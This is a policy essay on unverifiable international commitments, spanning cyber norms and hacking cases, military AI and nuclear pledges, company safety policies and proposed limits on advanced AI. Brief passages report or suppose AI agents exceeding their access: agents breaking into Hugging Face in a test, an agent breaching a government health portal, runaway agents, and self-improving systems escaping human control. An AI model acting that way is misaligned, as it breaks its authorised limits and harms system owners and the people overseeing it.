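The decline began more than a year before the promise, so the promise cannot have started it, though it may have deepened or prolonged it. The drop before Xi's visit suggests that Beijing could restrain at least some of its hackers when it had a reason. The indictments and the threat of sanctions were probably the main reasons. The promise then let Xi make a concession without admitting that his army had stolen anything, and let Obama accept it without starting a trade dispute.

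In return for China's promise, the United States gave up the sanctions it had prepared. Critics can argue that it traded a real penalty for a lull in theft that was already under way, and they may be right. But sanctions might have brought Chinese retaliation instead of restraint, and Obama kept the power to impose them later. The more serious failure was that the United States had no penalty ready that was tied to the promise. By late 2017 American prosecutors had evidence of continued theft, but the government had only indictments of men it couldn't arrest and a tariff policy with other aims.

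The lasting change was China's acceptance, on paper, that spying for security differs from stealing for profit. After 2018, China continued to deny the thefts rather than claim a right to commit them. That was a gain for the norm, though it did little to help companies whose designs had been stolen.

### Eleven norms for every state

The American–Chinese agreement of 2015 also welcomed the UN experts' report of that July. The experts came from twenty countries, including the United States, Russia and China, and their report set out eleven voluntary norms. Eight encourage useful behaviour, such as sharing information about threats, reporting flaws in software and helping a state whose infrastructure is under attack. The other three are prohibitions. States should not attack the emergency teams that repair damaged networks, damage critical infrastructure, or knowingly let anyone use their territory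 for wrongful hacking.

Critical infrastructure means systems such as electricity, water, hospitals and telephone networks. The norm says that a state should not carry out or knowingly support hacking that intentionally damages such systems or stops them serving the public. But it applies only to activity "contrary to its obligations under international law", so on a strict reading it forbids only what the law already forbids. States disagree about how the law applies to hacking, and each decides for itself which of its systems are critical. Spying on a power company is outside the norm as long as it causes no damage or disruption. The norms are meant for peacetime. Once a war begins, the laws of war apply, and a power station can sometimes be a lawful target.

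All UN members have since endorsed these rules, most fully in 2021. They created no body to decide whether a state has broken them. The victim has to work out who was responsible and then persuade other governments to say so in public.

### Ukraine's power grid

On 23 December 2015 the UN General Assembly adopted a Russian-sponsored resolution calling on states to be guided by the new norms. The same afternoon hackers took over control systems at three Ukrainian electricity distributors and opened circuit breakers while operators watched on their screens. They also flooded a call centre with calls so that customers could not report the blackout, and wiped some of the companies' computers. About 225,000 customers lost power for between one and six hours, until engineers drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand. Almost exactly a year later another attack cut off power to part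 of Kyiv for about an hour.

Ukraine's security service blamed Russia within days of the first attack. Other governments took much longer. Britain publicly blamed Russian military intelligence, the GRU, in February 2020. That July the European Union imposed sanctions on the GRU unit responsible, which researchers call Sandworm, and in October American prosecutors charged six of its officers. The charges rested on American criminal law rather than the UN norm.

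For nearly five years, Russia faced almost no consequences beyond Ukrainian condemnation for the first confirmed blackout caused by hackers. Russia could have disputed whether peacetime rules applied, since Ukraine was already under armed attack in the east, but it denied involvement instead. The norm could not have deterred the attack, because its text was only five months old and the operation took many months to prepare. This single case is therefore weak evidence about whether such a norm could work once it was established. The slow response does more damage to the supporters' case, because other governments missed a chance to show that they took the rule seriously.

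### NotPetya

In June 2017 hackers inserted malicious software into an update for an accounting program that most Ukrainian businesses used. The software, known as NotPetya, demanded a ransom, but victims who paid could not recover their files. It spread through banks, ministries, hospitals and the radiation monitors at Chernobyl, and then to foreign companies with offices in Ukraine. The Danish shipping company Maersk had to reinstall its whole computer network and lost up to $300 million. The White House estimated the worldwide damage at about $10 billion.

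The international response was faster than after the blackouts. In February 2018 the United States and Britain blamed the Russian military, and Australia, Canada, Denmark and several other countries supported them. The White House called the attack "reckless and indiscriminate", and the British government said it showed disregard for Ukrainian sovereignty. Neither statement mentioned the infrastructure norm, which both countries had helped to write and which seemed to fit the case well.

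A month later the US Treasury sanctioned the GRU, partly because of NotPetya. This added little, because the GRU had been under American sanctions since December 2016 for interfering in the presidential election. The European sanctions and the American charges, which covered NotPetya as well as the blackouts, followed two years later. Together these penalties were tiny compared with the damage, and none reached the officials who had presumably approved the operation.

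Sandworm caused another blackout in Ukraine in October 2022, during the full-scale war, according to the security company Mandiant. In December 2025, hackers attacked Poland, which was not at war. They tried to sabotage more than thirty wind and solar farms and a plant that heats the homes of nearly half a million people, but electricity and heat stayed on. The Polish prime minister, Donald Tusk, said the evidence pointed to groups connected to the Russian security services, although investigators disagreed about which group was responsible.

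### Volt Typhoon

The infrastructure norm does not cover hackers who prepare to cause damage but have not yet done it. China Digital Times noted that soon after the 2015 agreement with China, American officials found suspicious software in power grids and telephone networks and could not tell whether it was meant to collect information or to shut the systems down.

In May 2023 Microsoft and the governments of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand reported that Chinese state hackers, whom Microsoft named Volt Typhoon, were inside American infrastructure, including on Guam, a Pacific island with large American bases. In February 2024 American agencies said the group had been in some networks for at least five years. The victims included water, energy and transport companies with few secrets worth stealing. The agencies concluded that the hackers were preparing to disrupt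 these services in a crisis, such as a war over Taiwan.

The 2024 warning was mostly technical advice to the companies and made no use of the UN norm, probably because the norm did not clearly help. Nobody had lost water or power, so China could argue that the norm prohibits damage and that it had caused none. In public, however, it denied everything and claimed that American agencies had invented the group. According to the Wall Street Journal, Chinese officials were less categorical at a private meeting in Geneva in December 2024, and the Americans present understood them to be linking the intrusions to American support for Taiwan.

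It was also awkward for the United States to object on principle. In 2019 the New York Times reported that American hackers had placed software in Russia's electricity grid that they could use for an attack, though Trump denied it. If this report and the account above are both right, major powers treat such preparation as a routine part of deterrence, and the norm has not changed that.

The practical consequences for China were modest. With a court's permission, the FBI removed Volt Typhoon's software from hundreds of home and office routers that the group had been using to hide its traffic, and companies searched their networks for intruders. These measures made the hacking harder for a while. The public accusations do not seem to have brought any sanctions aimed specifically at the group.

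### A permanent forum

A UN working group open to all member states discussed these issues from 2021 to 2025. It set up a directory of officials whom governments can contact in an emergency, such as an attack on a hospital in one country from a server in another. More than a hundred states joined. In July 2025 the group adopted its final report by consensus, despite the war in Ukraine. The report reaffirmed the eleven norms but did not make them binding or create a way to judge who had broken one. Russia and some other states still want a treaty, while Western governments would rather see states keep the existing promises first.

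The main decision was to replace the temporary groups with a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism. The report called for an organisational session by March 2026, a plenary meeting every year and a review conference every five years. One working group will deal with specific security problems and another with helping poorer countries improve their defences. The forum decides by consensus, so Russia, China and the United States can each block any finding against themselves.

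That timetable set aside much of 2026 for starting the forum, so it is too early to look for an effect on hacking. Because the forum is permanent, states no longer have to negotiate a new mandate every few years, when they could let the talks lapse. Diplomats also have a regular place to propose closing the gap that Volt Typhoon exposed. But the forum works by consensus, so the states with the most capable hackers would have to agree to give up something they find useful, which is unlikely.

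### A shared standard, or signing and carrying on

Supporters can point to a change in how governments make accusations. The American and British statements on NotPetya in 2018 did not mention the infrastructure norm. In May 2022 the European Union accused Russia of disabling a satellite network an hour before it invaded Ukraine, an attack that also cut the remote link to thousands of German wind turbines. The EU said this behaviour was contrary to expectations set by all UN members, including Russia.

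The United States was more explicit that September, after Iranian hackers attacked the Albanian government's computers and shut down online public services. The White House said that Iran had disregarded the norm against damaging infrastructure that serves the public, and noted that Albania regarded the affected networks as critical. Albania broke off diplomatic relations with Iran, and the US Treasury sanctioned Iran's intelligence ministry. This is the best example of the system working as its designers hoped, because a small country cited a standard that every government had endorsed and a powerful ally backed it within weeks.

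Within days of the break in relations, hackers disabled the computers at Albania's border crossings, and Albania blamed Iran again. A clear accusation of a broken promise, followed fairly quickly by penalties, had not stopped the same attacker from returning to the same victim. Sceptics can add that Russia helped to draft the norm, and that such conduct is not limited to America's rivals. Iran has blamed Israel, another of the twenty countries in the expert group, for hacks that shut down most Iranian petrol stations.

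Supporters reply that the norm may be preventing attacks without anyone noticing. Outside Ukraine, hackers have rarely caused blackouts, and no government openly claims the right to cause one in peacetime. As with poison gas, states' denials show that they expect disapproval. But there are other good explanations for the restraint. Cutting off another country's electricity is difficult, the effect is usually brief and the victim may retaliate. Secret access is also more useful to a state if it is saved for a war. The norm might add to these motives, but they are enough to explain the past decade's restraint without it.

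The 2015 promise about trade secrets was narrow and came with a credible threat, and visible hacking was low for at least several months afterwards. The UN norms, by contrast, cover every state and carry no penalty, and governments took years to respond to the first serious breach. Cyber operations have been exposed fairly often, much more often than secret biological weapons programs, but the response has usually been too weak to matter.

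### Whether anyone lowered their guard

There is very little sign that the cyber commitments caused false assurance. FireEye's researchers told FCW in 2016 that it would be unwise to pay less attention to China because of the decline. The Pentagon was already building up Cyber Command, its hacking and network defence organisation, and in 2018 it adopted a strategy of disrupting attackers inside foreign networks before they could strike. The US State Department said it was "closely monitoring" whether China kept the commitment, as Inside Cybersecurity reported, and the indictments show that investigators kept looking.

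Companies had even less reason to relax their defences. A bank or a hospital has to protect itself against criminals whatever Russia and China promise, and much of what keeps criminals out also hinders spies. Frequent attacks also keep companies constantly aware of the danger, while a biological defence laboratory has no such reminder. This is probably why the criticism that unverifiable agreements create false assurance applies so poorly to cyber pledges.

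Many defences were still weak. Volt Typhoon spent more than 300 days inside a small electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, before the FBI warned its managers. A utility that small is more likely to lack money and specialists than to be relying on a UN norm. In 2025 the Trump administration cut the staff of the main American civilian cyber defence agency by about a third, and dismissed the members of a board that was investigating a separate Chinese campaign against telephone companies. Officials said they were saving money and returning the agency to its core mission, and did not cite foreign governments' promises of restraint as a reason.

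## AI pledges already made that nobody can check

Promises about military AI are newer than those about hacking and often easier to break unnoticed. A power company notices when its computers stop working, but people hit by a missile usually can't tell whether a person or a program chose the target. Most of these promises are also vague about what they require, and the clearest concerns nuclear weapons.

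### The nuclear statement of 2024

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, two months before Biden left office. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." The readout does not define human control or set up a follow-up procedure. The newspaper Dawn reported that an official Chinese summary made the same point. In the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said it was the first time the two countries had made this statement.

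In 2022, the United States, Britain and France had made a broader promise to keep humans in control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. The Lima statement covers only the decision. A computer that launched missiles by itself would clearly breach it, but a false computer warning to a president that an attack was under way would not, as long as a person then gave the order to fire.

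Evidence of a breach would be in the software and standing orders of a nuclear command system. Neither government would show these to the other, because a rival that understood them might find a way to stop the missiles from launching. Unless an engineer defected or a contract leaked, the world might learn of the breach only from a launch.

The statement's effects are hard to find. In December 2024 the US Congress wrote into the annual defence act that AI should not weaken the principle that humans must act to carry out a president's nuclear orders. That was already American policy, so the act is poor evidence that the Lima meeting changed anything. China publishes very little about its nuclear command system.

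### Why both sides might keep the nuclear promise

Defenders of the statement can argue that neither government wants to break it. A leader who let a machine launch nuclear weapons would give up control over the most important decision a government can make, and a software fault could destroy the leader's own country. In the early 1980s, Soviet designers considered a system that would launch automatically if an American strike killed the leadership, but the system they built, known as Perimeter, left the final step to a few officers in a bunker.

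But the statement matters only if the two governments are in a coordination game, in which each prefers human control, though it would automate if it feared that the other had. China has some reason for that fear. The Pentagon estimated in 2024 that China had just over 600 warheads, while the United States had about 3,700, so Chinese planners have to worry that a fast first strike would destroy most of their force before anyone could respond. The Pentagon also believes China is building the means to launch as soon as it detects an attack, which leaves less time for people to think.

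In that situation, a joint statement gives each side a little more reason to expect restraint from the other. It also helps domestic opponents of automation, because a Chinese general or an American contractor who proposed an automatic launch system would have to explain why the president should break a public promise.

Even a small effect could be worth a lot, because the harm would be so large. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the statement lowers the chance that China automates its launch decisions from 3% to 2%, and that automation would do the United States 1,000 units of harm. The expected harm falls from 30 units to 20. The United States gives up nothing in return, since it never wanted an automatic system. False assurance would have to raise the harm from 1,000 units to 1,500 to cancel the benefit.

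### The case against the nuclear promise

Critics can say first that the statement committed the United States to nothing new, since it had made a broader promise two years earlier. China's agreement was a little more significant. In May 2024 an American official publicly urged China and Russia to make such a promise, and that September China declined to endorse an international document with similar wording. China may have had real reservations, or it may have been saving the concession for a summit.

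The omission of advice is a bigger problem. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that five American missiles were approaching. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided it was a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more than five. The system's satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as launches. Petrov could compare the report with what he knew about war and the system's faults. A modern program might combine satellite images, radar and intercepted messages into a single high-confidence conclusion, which an officer with a few minutes to act would find much harder to question.

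Militaries already rely on software like this in ordinary wars. Tefera and colleagues describe the American missile that destroyed an elementary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026. Iranian authorities recorded 168 deaths. A Military Times investigation found that the likely cause was old data in the Maven Smart System, a Pentagon intelligence platform, which still listed the school as part of a military compound. If that is right, the people involved trusted the system and so did not prevent the mistake.

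The remaining criticism is that the statement could make each government trust the other's systems too much. American officials might stop asking how reliable China's warning software is, or fly bombers near its coast during a crisis because they assume a calm person will interpret the radar. The earlier calculation left out this danger because it counted only the harm from a broken promise, and relying on faulty advice from software doesn't break the promise. Suppose there is a 20% chance that China relies on bad warning software, and that American complacency adds 60 to the expected harm if it does. Overall, complacency then adds 12 to the expected harm, which is more than the 10 the statement was worth.

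There is no public sign of such complacency, however. Both countries keep large nuclear forces ready in case the other attacks, and the American military still studies China's. The same readout also urged care with military AI in general, so an official who took it as an assurance that all was well would have misread it. The statement is probably worth having, though its effect is likely small. Adding the word "informing" would improve it, as would talks between the two militaries about how their warning systems can fail, and neither would require inspectors.

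### The Political Declaration and the military AI summits

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and issued a revised text that November. The revision dropped the promise to maintain human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on the use of nuclear weapons. It kept a list of good practices, such as that states should test military AI thoroughly, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, train staff not to rely on it too readily and be able to switch off a system that misbehaves.

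By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed the declaration, but Russia and China had not. It is a political commitment with no reporting duty. It would be very hard to show that a state had broken it, because so much depends on what counts as adequate testing or training. The result of the Minab strike, for example, was terrible and public, but a government could still say that it had tested the software and trained the people who used it.

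The declaration's standing is uncertain. Endorsing states met in Maryland in March 2024 and formed working groups, but the declaration has no secretariat to continue the work if its sponsor loses interest. The Trump administration has since turned down a similar text at one of the international summits on responsible military AI, which the Netherlands and South Korea began in 2023.

| Summit | States endorsing the final document | United States | China |
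|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of 85 attending | No | No |

The Hague document mainly called for responsible use and further discussion. The Seoul document, called a "blueprint for action", included human control over nuclear weapons. The text from A Coruña, in Spain, set out 20 principles, such as clear chains of command and human responsibility for AI weapons. It also asked governments to share information about how they oversee such weapons, where national security allowed. Britain, France, Germany, Canada, South Korea and Ukraine signed it.

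Support fell as the documents became more specific, though none of them was binding. Downs and colleagues would have predicted this, but the added detail was not the only cause. Some delegates said strained relations between the United States and its European allies had made other governments hesitate. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, said governments faced a prisoner's dilemma, because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to fall behind their adversaries.

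Governments sometimes refuse to make even a promise that nobody can enforce, which suggests they think it might restrict or embarrass them later. Critics can answer that the states best able to build these weapons were the ones that refused.

### The talks on autonomous weapons

Since 2014, diplomats in Geneva have been discussing autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human approval once a person activates them. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as mines, incendiaries and blinding lasers. In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles, including that humans remain responsible for decisions to use these weapons. The principles added no new law, although the existing laws of war apply to autonomous weapons as to any others.

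UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. Before the treaty's review conference that November, a group of government experts had agreed on elements of a possible set of rules but not on whether the rules should be binding, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting formal treaty negotiations. Around 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

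The conference works by consensus, so any one country could block the proposal. Russian objections to the procedure also forced several meetings early in the week to be cancelled, as The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reported. After negotiating through the night, delegates reached a compromise on Saturday 21 November. The experts have two more years to develop an "instrument" and will recommend whether it should be binding.

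Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of an immediate mandate to negotiate a treaty, noting that 163 states had backed a call for negotiations the month before in a UN General Assembly committee, where no state has a veto. The new mandate at least commits the parties to write something, which earlier rounds of discussion had not.

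Even a binding rule would be hard to police. Anews notes that public information often does not show how far a person was involved in an attack. In 2021 a UN panel reported that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones might have hunted retreating fighters in Libya the previous year without an operator's control. The manufacturer said that a person had to approve each strike, and nobody has settled the matter. A drone's wreckage may show what its software could do, but not which setting the operator had chosen. An army could also switch a weapon from human approval to full autonomy with a software update.

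Narrow definitions weaken these pledges further. China has said since 2018 that it supports a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but its definition covers only systems that a person can't stop once they have started. Few armies would want such a weapon, so China could keep that promise without changing its plans.

Tefera and colleagues warn that military AI may end up like biological weapons, with voluntary reports and no checks. They want willing states to leave the Geneva talks and write their own treaty, as the founders of the cluster munitions ban did. That would avoid the veto, but the leading developers would probably stay out, and Finland's experience with mines suggests that some members would leave if a neighbour used the weapons against them. Such a treaty might still make autonomous weapons politically harder to use. Campaigners for the cluster munitions ban could show photographs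 of unexploded bomblets, but autonomy is harder to photograph because a drone that chooses its own target looks much like one steered by a pilot.

### The US–China incident channel

The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI under Trump in September 2026, as part of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, during Xi's visit to Washington, the two governments promised to hold another by November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The two official versions, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the American one uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", instead of "AI".

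Part of this promise is easy to check, because each side knows whether the two have met and whether its calls were answered. China has left such calls unanswered before, as when its defence minister refused to speak to his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

It is much harder to know whether a government is reporting the incidents it should. Neither side has said publicly what counts as an incident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that one trigger might be an AI agent breaking into websites or other online systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

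The choice between Triolo's rule and Chan's would make a large difference. During a test in July 2026, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models. Triolo's rule would have required the United States to tell China about this, while Chan's might not have. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. That breach would probably fall outside both rules because it happened in a third country.

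Triolo also thinks each government must first require its own companies to report serious incidents, since it can't pass on incidents it doesn't know about. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that public statements do not specify who will staff the channel or what should happen after an alert.

The channel is a *confidence-building measure*, and it would be most useful when one side can already see that something is wrong. If a runaway American AI agent damaged a Chinese port, both sides would have a selfish reason to talk, because Beijing would want to know quickly whether it was under attack and Washington would want to explain. China would have less reason to report an accident inside one of its own laboratories, since doing so would reveal a weakness and perhaps a secret capability. American officials would have false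 assurance if they took silence to mean that nothing had happened.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and he called this one of the main achievements of the trip (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

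Bessent first said that under the agreement humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and later that no "major military operation" should start without a person. A drone that picks its own target in a minor skirmish might breach the first version but not the second. In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says only that the countries should guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it "under human control", with no reference to armed forces.

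This makes the Shenzhen understanding weaker than the Lima statement, although it appears to cover far more. In 2024 both governments put the same promise in their official summaries, so either could quote it back. If a Chinese drone swarm attacked a Taiwanese ship without human approval, Beijing could say it never agreed to Bessent's version. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

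The next round of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Bessent had earlier said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. At the end of the month it was unclear whether the meeting had taken place. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the limited results of the September summit might be close to the most that US-China relations allow, according to VOA. He said China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up.

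### Promises by companies

On 29 September 2026, four days after Xi's visit ended, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (Forbes, 2026, *White House releases 'Accord' between billionaire AI execs*; Associated Press). The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee them. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding" (NDTV).

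On paper the companies accepted more checking than the governments did. Anyone can see whether a company has appointed an auditor, and an auditor with access to the company may find problems that outsiders can't. How much this is worth depends on who picks the auditor, what the auditor may see and whether anyone publishes the findings. A company that pays its own auditor and keeps the report private has in effect promised to check itself. The accord was also only weeks old when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, too new to have had a visible effect on the companies' behavior.

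In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised in a published policy to pause the training or release of more powerful models if its safety measures had not kept up. The promise did not bind its rivals, and Anthropic itself judged whether its measures were good enough. An outsider would probably have learned of a breach only from an employee or from an accident.

Anthropic dropped this commitment in a new version of the policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that it made little sense for the company to bind itself alone while competitors raced ahead. The new version relies more on published safety plans and risk reports.

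Critics of unverifiable pledges can fairly say that the promise lasted only until keeping it might become expensive. Supporters can point out that Anthropic changed its policy in public instead of quietly ignoring it, much as Finland and its neighbours left the mine treaty openly. If the promise had meant nothing inside the company, Anthropic would have had little reason to accept criticism for removing it. Neither side can show what Anthropic would have done if the promise had required it to pause, because nobody outside the company knows how close it was to that point.

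The new condition resembles the conditional promises that some states made under the Geneva Protocol, but those states had each other's promises in return. Anthropic had none, so if it had paused, it alone would have borne the disadvantages while its competitors carried on. A mutual promise could change that if each company or government believed that the others were really stopping.

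## Would unverifiable limits on advanced AI be worth signing?

Nearly every proposal to limit advanced AI would have governments check on one another, but the proposals also contain promises that nobody knows how to check. If governments adopted those promises now, they would have to rely on trust, spies and informants. Whether such a promise is worth signing depends on what it covers and how much a government thinks it could gain by breaking it.

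### How much checking the proposals demand

Two civil society groups launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the United Nations in September 2025. It urges governments to agree on "clear and verifiable" prohibitions by the end of 2026, and more than 300 prominent people have signed it. The campaign doesn't endorse a particular list, but its examples include bans on letting AI launch nuclear weapons, on deploying systems that help people make weapons of mass destruction, and on building systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without human permission. It suggests that an independent body, like the agency that inspects nuclear sites, could check on companies and countries. As of late November 2026, the AI promises between Washington and Beijing provided for no such body.

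The most demanding proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence until it is safe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and inspectors would have to approve and monitor runs above 10²². DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as many operations as the ban would allow. Governments would also track down existing AI chips, follow new ones from the factory and give inspectors physical access to them. Nobody could keep more than 16 top-end chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a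 monitored site. The treaty would also outlaw research that advances towards superintelligence.

The calls of 2026 are milder. By August, employees of AI companies had published an open letter asking governments to "pace" development of the most advanced AI. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues replied that they weren't certain the benefits of pacing would outweigh the downsides. They still wanted the United States to speed up work on verification technology, so that rivals who distrust each other could make a deal later if they needed one.

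In September Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies give outside evaluators the same continuing access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on limits to the rate of progress, and that democratic governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that evaluators could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company does what it claims. Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reported that Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators. It also proposed legislation including "speed limits" to prevent AI from fully taking over the work of building its successors, but rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable.

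Embedded evaluators give the public a real way to verify what a company does. Governments would find it much harder to accept such evaluators from each other, because anyone with an employee's access could also gather secrets for their own government.

### Promises that leave few traces

Large training runs leave physical traces, including thousands of specialised chips and the electricity to run them, but better algorithms may leave none. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take less than 10²² in a little over four years. Under a treaty with fixed limits, anyone could then build it without telling an inspector. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the computation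 needed by a factor of about seven, or roughly two years' progress at once.

This is why their draft bans research as well as large training runs. They expect to enforce the ban with interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence, and think it helps that few people can do the work, by their estimate thousands or tens of thousands. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar method would suggest that somebody had done forbidden research. This would catch a cheat who used a secret discovery in an inspected run, but not one who tested it on a few chips somewhere else.

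Internal use is almost as hard to see. Two governments could promise not to let AI systems design more capable successors without human approval, but from the outside, a data centre where AI systems are doing that looks much like one where they are answering customers' questions. The draft treaty concentrates on training, and Scher and colleagues concede that controls on how people use finished models would require more invasive measures. Daley notes that some models now gain new abilities from extra computation while they are running, so there is no new training run to count.

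Like the ban on biological weapons, promises about offensive uses of AI depend on purpose. Before the September summit, Amodei hoped that Trump and Xi might agree not to use AI to develop such weapons, according to *Silly* (2026), a hostile post on a personal blog. The Biological Weapons Convention already forbids biological weapons however they are designed, so this promise would mostly repeat it. The *Global Call*'s example on hacking would forbid the "uncontrolled release" of AI agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure, so a government that built such agents but kept them under control could say it had complied.

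### Why sceptics would hold out for more

Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) compared five security arrangements in *Governing dual-use technologies* and concluded that verification is essential. Their main evidence is the contrast between the nuclear and chemical inspectorates, which had real powers, and the Biological Weapons Convention, under which the Soviet Union ran its secret programme until defectors exposed it. They expect AI's strategic value to make verification necessary for any agreement.

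The case studies by Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors are useful because they can confirm an accusation. In their account of Iran, an opposition group revealed the secret nuclear programme in 2002, and inspectors then found that Iran had broken its obligations. The Security Council used that finding to justify sanctions. No inspectors could do the same for Sverdlovsk under the biological weapons convention. This is a strong argument for having inspectors, but it doesn't show that the convention was worse than no ban, because Wasil and colleagues didn't compare the two.

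Soon after American researchers used AI to design new viruses, James Lewis wrote about possible responses in an article for CEPA, a Washington research organisation. One option was a bare pledge by the American, Chinese and Russian presidents not to use AI to develop advanced biological weapons. He thought this unlikely because China and Russia were preoccupied and the Trump administration preferred to talk about trade. He called demands for an international agreement "premature" and wanted governments to amend existing treaties instead.

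Part of this is out of date, since Trump and Xi have now discussed AI at two meetings. Amending the biological convention has also proved very slow. But Lewis's point about bargaining still matters. He recalled that in earlier talks on conventional arms, China liked to propose limits that covered American weapons and left out its own. Either side could try this with AI by proposing a cap on computation if the other has more chips, or restrictions on a method only the other uses.

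The National Institute for Public Policy objected in July 2026 that arms control was designed to count and cap weapons, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology and states compete over chips, factories, energy and talent. This objection only partly applies to the draft treaty, because inspectors can count chips, but it applies much more strongly to a ban on ideas.

Daley doubts that inspection could ever satisfy everyone. A government that fears espionage restricts what foreign monitors can see, which leaves them unsure whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the other country point to that uncertainty and demand more access, which makes the first government fear espionage more.

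This argument can also be used against the sceptics. If no amount of access will satisfy a determined opponent, insisting on verification before signing may mean never signing. Daley does not go that far. He wants the two sides to test monitoring methods together before their positions harden, and to agree in advance how much doubt they will accept. He also warns that verification can't create an interest in restraint, which is harder to answer. A country that expects a large and lasting lead has no reason to join.

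### The case for signing anyway

People who favour agreements on AI mostly defend weak commitments as a first step. The *Global Call* cites the Biological Weapons Convention as proof that hostile governments can cooperate. Those governments did sign the treaty, but one of them was expanding its weapons programme at the time. Scher and colleagues propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding restrictions as political support grows, because earlier arms control usually developed that way. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning research organisation in Washington, suggested that the two governments set up an emergency line, define what kind of threat would make them slow down, and set a date for a working group to meet.

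In a letter to the Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, Falcucci suggests that rivals may find it easier to agree on what they all stand to lose than on what each could gain. He objects to Amodei's description of China as a grave danger, which he thinks makes talks less likely.

None of these papers recommends an unverifiable limit as a permanent arrangement, but the earlier cases support a stronger argument for one. Suppose leaders in both countries privately fear losing control of a self-improving AI system, but each side continues because it expects the other to. A joint promise could reassure both of them, and a laboratory director in either country would know which experiments to refuse. If an accident later revealed that one side had run such an experiment, the other could accuse it of breaking its word. The promise could bring these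 benefits without inspectors, but only if both governments would rather have no race than win one.

### Would signing change who races?

Public statements give little sign that the United States and China are waiting for reassurance about each other before they limit AI. In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said "we can't pause", because the Chinese wouldn't. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Trump rejected Amodei's proposal with the words "whoever wins AI wins". The newsletter also quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development. These remarks don't settle the matter, because governments exaggerate their determination before a negotiation.

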